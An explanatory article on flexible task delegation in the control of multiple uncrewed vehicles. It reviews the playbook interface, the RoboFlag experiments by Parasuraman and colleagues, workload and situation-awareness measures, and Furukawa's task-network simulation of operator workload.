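# Experiments on flexible task delegation and operator workload in the control of multiple uncrewed vehicles

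## Delegating to uncrewed vehicles and measuring the operator's workload

In flexible task delegation, a human operator controlling uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or vessels with no one aboard) decides during the mission how much of the work to hand to automation. The operator may send one vehicle from point to point, give another a whole task such as patrolling a border, and soon change either arrangement. Since the early 2000s, researchers at universities, NASA and the US armed forces have compared this method with others, mostly in small laboratory simulations, to find out whether it improves mission outcomes and how much mental effort it requires from the operator.

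The practical reason for the work was to reduce staffing. According to *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002), the uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each, many of them busy with joysticks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. Because no one can steer five aircraft by joystick at once, the vehicles must do more by themselves, and the operator needs a way to tell them what to do.

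### One job, commanded three ways

Suppose an operator must use four drones to watch a road between two towns until dusk. The operator could command them by waypoints, which are positions on a map. An autopilot holds the altitude and makes the turns, but the operator chooses every position. If each drone needs eight waypoints, the operator must give 32 commands, and more whenever a truck needs closer inspection.

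The same operator could use plays, which are named, preprogrammed behaviors that an operator assigns to one or more vehicles with one command. Here the operator might select "patrol road", pick a drone and mark a stretch of road, and software would work out the route, speed and camera angle. The whole job would take four such commands. Or the operator could state a mission goal, such as "report every vehicle that travels between the towns before dusk", and leave a planning program to decide how many drones to use and where.

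The difference between a play and a goal matters most when circumstances change. *Delegation Architectures* (Miller) distinguishes five ways to instruct a subordinate: by a goal, by a full or partial plan, by things to avoid, by things the plan must include, and by a statement of priorities. A subordinate given a goal must reach it by any available means or report that it cannot, while one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome. If drivers leave the road for a farm track, drones running the play "patrol road" will keep patrolling an empty road, while a planner given the broader goal may send one to the track, provided its designers allowed for that. The boundary between plays and goals is not sharp in practice. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes a play as a goal combined with a limited range of acceptable methods.

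Delegation granularity is the size of the piece of work that one command hands over. It has two dimensions, both of which Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, sets out. Abstraction is how high the command stands in a hierarchy of tasks. Miller's example is a mission called "Overfly target", in which a drone flies near a target and photographs it. An operator can order the whole mission, or order its parts in turn (get airborne, fly to the target), or replace the flight to the target with a string of waypoints. Aggregation is how much equipment the command covers, from a single camera to a squad of aircraft. The two often rise together, but they need not:

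| Abstraction | One drone | Four drones |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | "Drone 2, fly to the bridge" | "All drones, fly to the bridge" |
| Play | "Drone 2, patrol the northern stretch" | "All drones, patrol the road" |
| Mission goal | "Drone 2, report every vehicle that crosses the bridge" | "Report every vehicle that travels between the towns" |

Several of the experiments used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture-the-flag. In RoboFlag, a "superplay" is a command that combines several plays and needs more than one robot.

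Miller adds a third property, authority, which is how far the automation may act without the operator's approval. For example, when fog closes in, one program might redraw a patrol route and wait for approval, while another flies the new route unless the operator overrides it. The operator has delegated the same task over the same drones in both cases, but the first program requires an action every time, while the second requires only attention. Miller lists seven grades of authority, from full freedom to none, and allows different grades for different parts of one mission.

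### Who decides what to automate

The experiments compare four arrangements. One is manual control, in which the operator directs the vehicles at a low level. In RoboFlag, this means sending robots to waypoints, never steering them continuously; in other experiments, it can mean flying the aircraft or pointing the camera by hand.

With fixed automation, the operator cannot change what is automated or at what level, as with four drones that can only run "patrol road". This spares the operator a decision, but the automation can be badly timed. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of an airliner's flight computer, which pilots must reprogram in the last minutes of descent if the controller changes the runway. The computer then adds work when the crew has least time for it. Fixed automation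 also invites complacency, meaning too little checking of automation that has usually been reliable. The same paper describes a battlefield simulation in which an aid recommended which enemy unit to engage. The accuracy of people's decisions fell drastically when the recommendation was wrong, and it fell more with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time than with one that was right 60 percent of the time, presumably because people had less reason to doubt the more reliable aid.

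One remedy is to vary the level of automation during the mission. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level itself, in response to a critical event, a drop in the operator's measured performance, a physiological signal such as heart rate, or a model's prediction that the operator will struggle. In one experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, software took over target identification only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map.

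In flexible delegation, also called adaptable automation, the operator changes the level of automation. *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Miller, Draper and colleagues, 2013) describes the aim as giving the operator all the freedom that a supervisor has to instruct, redirect and overrule well-trained people. This gives the operator one more thing to decide, but a system that changes its own level of automation may surprise its operator.

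### The playbook

Most of the delegation interfaces in these experiments derive from an idea developed by Christopher Miller and colleagues. *A High-Level "Tasking" Interface for Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Miller, Pelican and Goldman, 1999) presented an early version, and the 2002 paper worked it out for teams of vehicles under the name "playbook". The idea is modeled on American football, where the quarterback names a play that the whole team has learned and each player adapts it to the situation on the field. Because the team has already agreed on what the play means, the quarterback can start complicated joint behavior with a few words, without directing every player's movements.

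Software has no such training, so the designers gave it a task model, a hierarchy that records which subtasks make up a mission, in what order they may occur and which are optional. The operator's commands and the planning software both use this model. In the 2002 prototype, which was used to plan missions from the ground, the operator first selected a mission type such as "Airfield Denial" and then had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually by clicking on a map. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner, or open up a part of the mission, such as the flight to the target, and specify the formation, the aircraft or the individual waypoints. The planner filled in whatever the operator had left open. It reported a conflict if the instructions could not work, for example because the target was beyond the aircraft's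 fuel range. Five selections were enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

That gain in speed reduces the operator's control over detail, as Miller and colleagues acknowledged. An operator who orders a drone to "reconnoiter" an area gives a complex instruction quickly but lets the drone choose its path and speed. More exact instructions take more time. A playbook is also limited by the plays it contains. Researchers call an event for which no available play works well a non-optimal play event, and the operator must then fall back on lower-level control. The farm track in the road example is such an event if nobody has written a play for following a vehicle across open country.

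The 2002 paper listed several expected benefits, including better situation awareness, performance and health, and a more balanced workload. It argued mainly that an operator who creates and reviews the vehicles' plans stays engaged with what the vehicles are doing, whereas one who only watches may not. This argument was based on how people delegate to one another and still needed testing with operators controlling vehicles.

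Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, set out the standard argument for flexible delegation. They predicted that it would improve situation awareness, how accurately people choose when to use automation, and the combined performance of operator and vehicles, while keeping workload "at a manageable level". Manageable workload need not be low, and the "more balanced" workload they also expected means fewer peaks and idle stretches, so the average could stay the same or even rise. They accepted that choosing what to automate takes time and mental effort, known as the decision overhead. The prediction holds only if this overhead is smaller than the benefit. In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo considered the evidence preliminary and doubted that anyone yet knew whether the benefit would persist under high workload and stress.

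Task tempo is how often events require the operator to decide or act. A choice that takes five seconds is trivial if events come every two minutes but serious if they come every ten seconds. Switch cost is the extra time an operator needs to give a different kind of command from the last one rather than repeat the same kind. Flexible interfaces encourage switching, so they may cause this delay more often.

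### Measuring performance, workload and awareness

The simplest measures are whether the mission succeeded and how long it took. If a mission has several parts, researchers may combine the results into one score. For example, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, weighted four tasks by priority, with high-value targets first and chat messages last. Such a score depends on the weights, which a different commander might have set differently. Mission results are also a poor measure of how close the operator was to failing. Two operators may both report every vehicle on the road, one easily and the other with no attention left for a fifth drone or a radio call.

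Reaction time, the interval between an event and the operator's response, is more sensitive, but it combines the time spent noticing the event, deciding what to do and working the controls. An interface that needs one click will give shorter reaction times than one that needs six, even if the operators think equally hard. Reaction time also has to be interpreted together with accuracy, since people can respond faster by being careless.

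Experimenters often measure an operator's spare attention by adding a secondary task, such as answering messages or listening for a call sign. If responses become slower or less accurate when the operator switches from plays to waypoints, using waypoints probably demands more attention. This inference assumes that operators put the main task first and give the secondary task only their spare attention. Some will do the reverse, and the secondary task also adds to the workload it is meant to measure.

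Workload here means the mental demand of a task on the operator, and the usual way to measure it is to ask. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, derived from 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation and supervisory control. It asks for ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. In the original procedure the person also compares the six items two at a time, 15 comparisons in all, and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight *w* is the number of times the person picked it, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings *r*:

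overall workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

On a scale from 0 to 100, a mental demand rating of 80 with a weight of 5 adds about 27 points to the total. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the ratings directly, and some use a shortened questionnaire, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

A single total can also hide what went wrong. An operator who rates mental demand at 90 and everything else at 30 has the same plain average, 40, as one who rates frustration at 90 and everything else at 30. Yet the first had a hard problem and the second perhaps a clumsy interface. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full version partly because it gives more insight than a short one. The questionnaire's timing is also a weakness when studying delegation. As *Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out, people fill it in after the task, and they have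 to summarize the whole task in one set of ratings. Ten frantic seconds spent choosing between a play and manual control may barely affect the rating of a ten-minute mission.

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Some experimenters ask operators to rate their own awareness. This is quick, but an operator who missed a truck doesn't know it and may still give a high rating. Questions with right answers avoid this problem. In the simulation of Parasuraman and colleagues, operators received yes-or-no questions during the mission about what was on the map and what it implied. The researchers also measured change detection, the share of changes to the map's icons that the operator noticed. A low share suggests that awareness has slipped, because people often miss changes on a display when their attention is elsewhere.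 A high share is weaker evidence of good awareness, because an operator can see an icon move without understanding why it matters.

### Reading the results

Most of these experiments use a within-subjects design, in which every participant tries every condition. Comparing each participant's own results across conditions removes much of the variation caused by large differences in skill, which makes small samples more informative. However, trying one condition can affect performance in the next, which is called carry-over. For example, participants who use waypoints before plays may do better with plays merely because they have practiced, so experimenters vary the order between participants. A between-subjects design, in which each participant tries only one condition, avoids carry-over but needs more participants.

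Researchers often vary two things at once. Suppose participants watch the road with waypoints and with plays, in light and in heavy traffic, and the average time to find a wanted truck comes out as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Plays | 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |

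A main effect is the difference one factor makes when the results are averaged over the other. Here, the main effect of the interface is that plays save five minutes. An interaction means that the size or direction of one factor's effect depends on the other. In this example, plays save two minutes in light traffic and eight in heavy traffic. Interactions can matter more than main effects. If plays saved five minutes when the truck took the road and lost five when it took the farm track, the main effect would be zero, but an operator would still want to know which route to expect.

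Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the condition had no effect. With a dozen participants, a real increase in workload can easily fail to reach this threshold, so a small study that finds no significant difference in NASA-TLX scores between flexible and fixed control has not shown that flexible control adds no workload.

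## RoboFlag: plays, manual control or both against an unpredictable opponent

Miller and colleagues based their argument for playbooks on how people delegate to one another. Researchers used RoboFlag for an early test of that argument on operators commanding robots. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had participants supervise up to eight simulated robots with plays, manual control or both. Participants performed best with both, although they rated their workload slightly higher.

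### The game and the operator's screen

Researchers at Cornell University developed RoboFlag to study the control of vehicle teams that have a human operator. Each team tries to take the other's flag while protecting its own. Shankar, Jin and colleagues describe version 2.0 of the game, with six robots on each side, in *Comparing the Usability of RoboFlag Interface Alternatives*. The robots start in their team's Home Zone, in a corner of the field, and score by reaching the enemy flag and returning there. The team's own flag stands in the Defense Zone, a circle in the middle of its half. As in the children's game, defenders stop intruders by tagging them, and they try to do this in an Attack Zone before the intruders reach the Defense Zone.

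A robot can travel only 30 meters before it must return to the Home Zone for fuel. It sees only part of the field, which the screen marks with a yellow cone. The simulation also includes delays and incomplete information, so the map may not show every opponent and a robot may not respond at once.

The map of the field fills most of the screen. A panel below it lists each robot's type, fuel and status, and the command buttons are at the lower right. Shankar, Jin and colleagues, in *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness*, describe eight commands:

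| Command | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Circle Offense | Tries to capture the opponent's flag |
| Decoy and Attack | Tries to capture the flag with the help of a decoy |
| Guard Position | Guards a spot that the operator chooses |
| Patrol | Guards its own side of the centerline |
| Chaser | Looks for the nearest opponent and chases it |
| Destination | Tries to reach a point that the operator chooses |
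| Go | Returns to the Home Zone |
| Stop | Stops |

Destination is the closest of these to manual control. To intercept an intruder using Destination, the operator has to find the intruder on the map, click on a point ahead of it and click again whenever it turns. Chaser does this with one command, which leaves the operator free to look at the other robots.

In the experiments, software controlled an opposing team with as many robots as the participant's. The researchers varied this team's "posture", or how it divided its effort between attack and defense. An offensive opponent sent its robots after the participant's flag and left its own exposed. A defensive opponent kept its robots near home, which made its flag hard to reach but left the participant's fairly safe. A mixed opponent did some of both. Participants who did not know which posture to expect had to divide up their own robots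 before they could tell. If they sent too many forward, an offensive opponent could take their flag, but any robots they kept back had little to do against a defensive one.

### The 2003 study

In 2003, Parasuraman, Galster and Miller published *Human Control of Multiple Robots in the RoboFlag Simulation Environment*, an early study with version 2.0. They varied the opponent's style of play and the uncertainty of the environment, and collected ratings of workload and situation awareness. Shankar and colleagues report that overall situation awareness did not differ significantly between the conditions.

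That result says little about what the operators knew, because of how the questionnaire works. Shankar and colleagues, who based their own questionnaire on the one from 2003, used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. Participants rate three things from 1 to 7: how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. The ratings combine into one score:

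situation awareness = understanding + attention available − attention demanded

The score ranges from −5 to 13. Demand is subtracted from the score, so a harder game lowers it even for an operator who knows exactly where every robot is. SART also has the usual weakness of self-ratings. Miller and Parasuraman expected flexible delegation to improve situation awareness, but the 2003 finding compares opponents and environments, so it doesn't test this. The abstract of the 2005 paper contains no result on situation awareness.

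### The two experiments of 2005

Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants a simple form of the playbook interface. In Experiment 1, it increased the rate of successful missions and reduced mission time when the opponent's posture was unpredictably offensive or defensive. Because more missions succeeded, participants probably did not save time by rushing carelessly. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but no participant numbers, success rates or mission times, and it does not name the interface used for comparison.

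Experiment 2 compared kinds of control more directly. Participants performed better when they could use both plays and manual control than when the interface restricted them, but they rated their workload slightly higher. The abstract does not give the size of either difference.

Comparing the combined interface with plays alone shows what an operator gains from being able to send robots to chosen points, and comparing it with manual control alone shows what the plays add. The combined interface had an unfair advantage because it contained every command in the restricted interfaces. An operator who chose perfectly, without spending any time or effort on choosing, could never do worse with it. Real operators can, because they may hesitate between two ways of giving an order or choose the wrong one. Experiment 2 therefore shows that, in this game, the extra commands helped more than having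 to choose among them hurt. This balance can change, as in Experiment 3 of the same paper, where flexible interfaces helped with four robots but no longer with eight.

### Why a second kind of control might help

One possible explanation is that plays fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and that an operator who also has manual control can then override them.

For example, the Chaser play sends a robot after the nearest opponent, which is not always the most dangerous one. Suppose one opponent loiters near the defender while another heads for the flag from farther away. Chaser will send the defender after the first. An operator with both kinds of control can use Destination to put the defender between the second opponent and the flag, then order Chaser again once the danger has passed. An operator with only plays has to look for another play that happens to put the robot in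 the right place, while one with only manual control can position the defender exactly but may be too busy moving the other robots to notice the second opponent in time.

This account explains why both restricted interfaces could do worse, for opposite reasons. It also suggests that the extra workload came from deciding when and how to override a play, since the operator has to keep checking whether the play is working and, if it is not, work out a better move. Operators who can only use plays have less reason to check them so closely, since they can do less about a failure.

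But an unpredictable posture does not by itself make manual control necessary. Suppose an operator orders three robots to patrol the centerline and the opponent turns out to be defensive. Patrol is the wrong play because no robots are coming to attack, but the operator can correct the mistake with another play, Circle Offense. Here the operator needs a varied set of plays and the freedom to switch between them. Manual control becomes valuable when every available play handles the situation badly, as in the Chaser example. An opponent whose posture varies could leave operators with the wrong play running or with no good play to choose, and mission success and time do not show which happened more often.

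Records of the participants' commands could help settle this. If brittleness is the right explanation, operators should have switched to manual control mostly after a play began to go wrong, and the missions in which they did so should have gone better than similar ones in which they left the play running. If they mostly used manual control at the start, to place robots before ordering a play, the benefit came from combining two useful tools and had little to do with rescuing failed plays. The abstract reports no such analysis.

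### Was unpredictability the cause?

The paper's results fit the idea that flexible control is most useful when operators cannot predict what will happen. To test that idea, researchers would have to vary the opponent's predictability and the type of control separately. Some participants would know that the opponent always attacks, while others would face an opponent whose posture changed without warning. Both groups would use plays alone, manual control alone and both together. If the brittleness account is right about unpredictability, adding manual control to plays should help more against the changing opponent than against the predictable one, a statistical interaction between predictability and control type.

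Experiment 2 showed that having both kinds of control was better in the games participants played, but the abstract describes no comparison with a predictable opponent. Having both might have helped just as much against an opponent whose plan participants knew, since plays save time on routine movement and waypoints allow exact positioning in any game.

Experiment 1 comes closer, but its reported result is ambiguous. The delegation interface improved performance "when the opponent 'posture' was unpredictably offensive or defensive". This could mean that the interface helped less, or not at all, against predictable opponents, which is the interaction the argument depends on. It could also mean that every participant faced an unpredictable opponent, in which case the experiment did not test predictable ones. Even on the first reading, the result would support the delegation interface as a whole,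 without showing that manual control was the part that helped.

How long the uncertainty lasted also matters. If an opponent picks a posture at the start and keeps it, an attentive operator will know that posture after its robots' first few moves. An opponent that changes posture halfway through would stay unpredictable for longer and be a much harder test of any set of plays. A mixed posture could also be harder than a pure one because the operator has to attack and defend at once, so worse performance against a mixed opponent may be due to the extra work rather than surprise.

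Another difficulty is that the combined interface offered both more commands and a second kind of command. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving one group plays plus manual control and another group the same plays plus some new ones. If the new plays helped as much as manual control did, the operators had needed a larger playbook. If manual control helped more, that would be better evidence that people need a way to act outside the playbook. The difference would matter to designers because they can always write more plays but cannot foresee every situation.

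Two years later, Parasuraman and others involved in the work were cautious about how far the results extended. Their design proposal, *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007), described the RoboFlag work as a partial validation of delegation on a relatively simple task. It called for tests in tactically realistic scenarios before anyone built the idea into battlefield systems, and listed increased or unbalanced workload and long switching times as possible drawbacks. Elsewhere it less accurately cited the 2005 paper as evidence that the benefit of adaptive over static automation was "well documented".

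Freedy and colleagues planned a more realistic scenario, in which one operator would use two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter to clear a route for a convoy, finding a mined car and dealing with any enemy forces nearby. During the mission, the researchers would introduce obstacles in the road, lost communications and mechanical failures. The 2005 experiments varied the opponent's tactics, which are only one source of surprises. An operator who handles a sudden attack well may not do as well when a robot loses communications, since manual control cannot work on a vehicle that isn't receiving commands.

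### What the rise in workload could mean

The small increase in rated workload in Experiment 2 may reflect the effort of choosing between plays and manual control. The ratings cannot show this directly because they cover the whole mission, including the effort of watching the robots and working the controls. Participants with both kinds of control may have given more commands, or worked harder because they saw more chances to do well.

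Parasuraman and colleagues also studied the question with a computer model. In task-network modeling, an analyst breaks a job into steps, such as checking a robot's position or picking a command, and specifies how long each step takes and what can follow it. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs through the network many times, drawing the uncertain values at random, to produce a range of outcomes. The model's results closely matched the changes in workload measured across interface types. This suggests that the structure of the operator's job could explain much of the pattern without reference to participants' preferences. The match would be more impressive if the team had fixed the model's assumptions before seeing the participants' data, which is unclear from the abstract.

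The screen's design may also have made choosing harder than necessary. In version 2.0, the play buttons were in no apparent order, so an operator in a hurry had to search for the right one. Shankar and colleagues made two new versions and tested them with 24 volunteers at Vanderbilt University. One version grouped the buttons into offensive, defensive and general commands and hid the game settings. The other also changed each robot's color to show its fuel level and its shape to show its type of play.

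The volunteers rated how easy it was to decide on a play at 2.75 out of 7 with the original screen, and at 6.33 and 6.54 with the two new ones. The plays were the same on all three screens, but the volunteers' rating of whether there were enough of them rose from 4.0 to 6.33 and 6.63. Shankar and colleagues also found that the average situation awareness score, calculated with the SART formula, rose from 0.71 with the original screen to 6.83 and 7.54 with the new ones.

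The new screens probably account for only part of these differences. Every volunteer used the original screen first, in a ten-minute training session, and so had more practice by the time they used the new ones. This seems to have affected the ratings, because the volunteers rated the arrangement of the robots' status panel as significantly more logical on the first new version than on the original screen (5.37 against 4.71), even though the panel was identical on both. The researchers did not record game scores, so it is unknown whether the volunteers played better with the new screens.

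Still, searching through disordered buttons takes effort, and better labeling can remove that effort without changing what the operator may delegate. If the participants in Experiment 2 used a similar screen, some of their extra workload may have come from finding the command they wanted rather than deciding how much to delegate.

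## RoboFlag: eight interfaces with four and eight robots

In Experiment 2, participants did better with plays and manual control together than with a restricted interface. In Experiment 3, Parasuraman and colleagues tested eight interfaces that gave the operator different kinds of freedom, using teams of four and eight robots. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight. Squire, Furukawa and others had already reported this experiment in *Adaptability and Flexibility Are Key!* (2004).

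This result is awkward for the playbook idea, because the armed forces most want flexible delegation for large teams, where it may not help. How serious this is depends on why the advantage disappeared, and the experiment leaves several explanations open.

### The grid of interfaces

The interfaces differed in abstraction and aggregation, the two dimensions of delegation granularity. Furukawa describes the options in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005). With waypoint control, the operator sent robots to points on the map. The plays were circle offense, circle defense and patrol border, and the superplays were offense, defense and mixed. Depending on the interface, an order went to one robot, every robot, or as many as the operator selected. The most flexible interface also let the operator select the level of abstraction.

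The full grid has 16 cells, of which the researchers tested eight:

| Abstraction | One robot at a time | A group | All robots | Operator selects the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Individual-waypoint | – | All-waypoint | Select-waypoint |
| Play | Individual-play | – | – | Select-play |
| Superplay | – | – | All-superplay | Select-superplay |
| Operator selects the level | – | – | – | Select-select |

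One of the empty cells represents an impossible combination, since a superplay needs more than one robot. Furukawa calls the four interfaces in the right-hand column flexible and the other four restricted.

Suppose two of an operator's four robots are attacking when two opponents break through on the left. With individual-waypoint, the operator has to position each defender separately. With all-waypoint, the operator can't send the defenders left without sending the attackers too, which ends the attack. With individual-play, the operator can order each defender to run circle defense, and the robots then react to the intruders on their own. With all-superplay, the operator can only switch the whole team to "mixed" or "defense". The select interfaces let the operator select both defenders and give them one order. With select-select, the operator also chooses whether that order is a waypoint,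 a play or a superplay.

In this experiment, "flexible" mostly means that the operator could choose which robots received an order. Only select-select let the operator change the level of abstraction, as participants could in Experiment 2. An advantage for the flexible interfaces as a class is therefore mainly evidence about aggregation. Finding out what mixing waypoints and plays added would require comparing select-select with the other three select interfaces.

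The restricted interfaces also had different handicaps. Operators who commanded robots one at a time took longer but could still give each robot a different order, while those who could command only the whole team couldn't split it by hand. This makes the result with eight robots more surprising than it looks. Placing eight robots individually takes twice as many orders as placing four, so the time saved by commanding several at once should grow with the team, and something else must have cancelled that gain.

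### What changed with eight robots

Furukawa writes in the abstract that the benefit of the flexible interfaces was "somewhat reduced", but in the account of the results that it was eliminated. Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that it was eliminated. These descriptions could both be accurate if the flexible interfaces kept a small lead that was no longer statistically significant. The size of any remaining lead would matter to a designer.

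Participants reported more workload with eight robots than with four. Their ratings also differed between interfaces, by an amount that depended on the number of robots (a significant interaction). Participants found the three waypoint-only interfaces more laborious than the ones that offered only plays or superplays.

The laborious interfaces included all-waypoint, which moves the entire team with a single order. Evidently, giving few orders does not guarantee an easy job. A robot told to patrol will react to an intruder, but one sent to a point will not, so the operator has to watch and react for it. Select-waypoint was also laborious, although it counts as flexible. The ratings therefore followed abstraction more clearly than flexibility. Furukawa's comparison of waypoint-only interfaces with the others leaves out select-select, where choosing ought to take the most effort.

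The researchers suggested that full flexibility demands extra mental work, and that operators with eight robots no longer had the capacity for it. This extra work is the decision overhead that Miller and Parasuraman later discussed. The explanation is plausible, but other causes could produce the same result.

One possible explanation is that busy operators stopped using their freedom to choose. Someone who has eight robots to watch may order only one superplay for the whole team, even with select-select available. Such an operator will do about as well as one who has only all-superplay, so the flexible interface loses its advantage even though having the choice hasn't harmed performance. If choosing did real harm, operators with select-select should have done worse than those with a good restricted interface. The reported result is that the flexible interface lost its advantage, not that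 it did worse, which fits either explanation. Records of the orders that participants gave would help to separate them.

Another possibility is that scores with the restricted interfaces rose to match those with the flexible ones. A robot running the wrong play is a quarter of a four-robot team but only an eighth of an eight-robot team. With eight robots, an operator may be able to guard the flag and attack at the same time even if some robots are badly placed. Precise orders would then matter less in a larger team, which could explain the result without operator overload. Comparing each interface's scores with four and eight robots would show whether scores fell with the flexible interfaces or rose with the restricted ones.

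Participants with eight robots to command also had eight opponents to watch, so it is also unclear which of the two accounts for any difference between the four-robot and eight-robot conditions. A 2005 follow-up with twelve paid participants gave the operator either more or fewer robots than the simulated opponent, and either a flexible or a restricted interface. Both the number of robots and the type of interface affected how well operator and robots worked together. The researchers again found that automated behaviors had timing problems, which they attributed to brittleness, meaning that a play may do something sensible at a moment when it no longer suits the game.

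This supports the general case for letting operators step in, but it does less to explain the lost advantage. Team size and interface may each affect the outcome even if the benefit of flexibility does not shrink as the operator's team grows. Only an interaction between the two would show that it shrinks, and an interaction would be hard to detect with twelve people unless it were large.

### Furukawa's simulated operator

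Furukawa, who helped run the experiment, tried to support the overload explanation with a computer model of the operator. The model calculates how much mental work each interface should cause, from assumptions about what operators do and how long they take.

To build the task network, Furukawa used data from the experiment to divide the operator's work into three parts: recognizing the state of the game, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Furukawa then split each part into smaller tasks. Each task has to be small enough that the demand on the operator can be treated as constant while it lasts.

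The program draws the duration of each task from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, cut off so that no task takes a negative amount of time. Each task also has ratings for how heavily it loads five mental resources: vision, hearing, thinking, movement and speech. Furukawa took these from an existing database. The program combines them into a momentary load and adds up the load over the whole run, so the result depends on both how demanding the tasks are and how long they last:

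total workload = *L*₁*t*₁ + *L*₂*t*₂ + … + *L*ₙ*t*ₙ

where *L* is the load of a task and *t* is the time spent on it. For example, suppose that deciding has a load of 12 and watching the map a load of 6 (both figures are invented). An operator who spends 10 seconds of a minute deciding and 50 watching has a total of 120 + 300 = 420. If an interface with more options doubles the time for deciding, the total rises to 240 + 240 = 480.

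Two assumptions distinguish the interfaces from one another. One concerns how often the operator has to intervene by hand to keep the mission on course, for instance by giving some robots a new play after a superplay has stopped suiting the situation. Furukawa assumed that this happens most often with waypoints and least often with superplays, and more often with eight robots than with four. The paper prints these probabilities:

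| Aggregation and team size | Waypoint | Play | Superplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 4 robots | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |
| All, 8 robots | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Select, 4 robots | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Select, 8 robots | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The probability of an intervention halves when the operator uses plays instead of waypoints and doubles when the team grows from four robots to eight. Select-waypoint with four robots has a probability of 0.2, so select-play has 0.1 with four robots and 0.2 with eight. If the program used this probability every time the operator checked on the robots, ten checks in a select-play run would lead to two interventions on average with eight robots, compared with one with four. By assumption, then, an operator running plays with eight robots intervenes as often as one placing four robots by waypoints.

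The 0.75 for superplays with eight robots very probably has a misplaced decimal point and should be 0.075. Every other entry doubles between four robots and eight, and twice the four-robot figure of 0.0375 is 0.075. Halving the 0.15 for plays gives the same result. The mistake seems to be confined to the printed table, because the simulated workload for all-superplay was much lower than participants had reported, which would be strange if the operator had to step in three times out of four.

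The other assumption is that decisions take longer when there are more options. With select-select, the simulated operator has to choose a waypoint, a play or a superplay, then decide how many robots should receive the order, and then carry it out. With all-superplay, the operator chooses one of three superplays and does not select robots. Furukawa does not report how much longer the decision takes with each interface.

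Furukawa then ran 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations for each interface and team size, or 16,000 in all, each covering 60 seconds of operation. The averages resembled the participants' ratings in several respects. Workload was higher with eight robots than with four, and higher with individual-waypoint and select-waypoint than with the interfaces that offered plays. It was also high with select-select, particularly with eight robots. The simulation clearly failed for all-waypoint and all-superplay, where the simulated workload was far too low.

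Furukawa suspected that the probabilities of intervention for these two interfaces were wrong. In the original table, intervention was less likely when every order went to the whole team. Furukawa replaced the "All" values with the "Select" values, which raised them by a third (from 0.3 to 0.4 for all-waypoint with eight robots, for example), and ran the two interfaces again. The new results were closer to the ratings. Furukawa concluded that the need to intervene may not depend on how many robots an order covers.

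### How far the simulation supports the overload explanation

The computer model that Parasuraman and colleagues found to match the workload ratings was probably this simulation or a closely related one, since Furukawa was one of the paper's authors. But the agreement only weakly supports the idea that choosing overloaded the operators, because most of it follows from the assumptions Furukawa built into the model.

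Furukawa had made intervention twice as likely with eight robots as with four, and twice as likely with waypoints as with plays, so the simulated operator worked harder with eight robots and with waypoints. Select-select caused a lot of work because Furukawa had assumed that choosing among more options takes longer. That assumption is reasonable, but it is also what is in dispute. Only measurements of real operators could show whether decisions in RoboFlag took long enough to matter.

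The statistics also add little. Furukawa reports a highly significant effect of team size on the simulated workload, with F(1, 15996) = 60.3. F compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them. But an analyst can run a simulation any number of times, and with 16,000 runs even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. By the usual conversion, team size accounts for about 0.4 percent of the variation that the analysis did not assign to other factors.

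The second round of simulations is a further weakness. Furukawa changed two sets of inputs after seeing where the model disagreed with the ratings, so the better match afterwards does not independently support the model. Furukawa could also have repaired the mismatch by assuming longer decisions with all-waypoint or a higher load for watching robots that cannot react by themselves, either of which would have raised the simulated workload. The simulations do not show which repair is correct, so the conclusion about intervention and aggregation is little more than a guess.

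More important still, the model estimates workload but does not measure who wins. The overload explanation is that operators with flexible interfaces played worse than they otherwise would have because they were overloaded. Even if the model's estimates matched the ratings perfectly, they would not show whether overload made operators play worse.

Furukawa cautiously concludes that the results "may suggest" that the explanation is valid, concedes that the model's fidelity is not high, and recommends the method for early design work. It seems useful for that purpose because, if the assumptions are roughly right, a designer can estimate which of several interfaces is likely to demand too much before building any of them.

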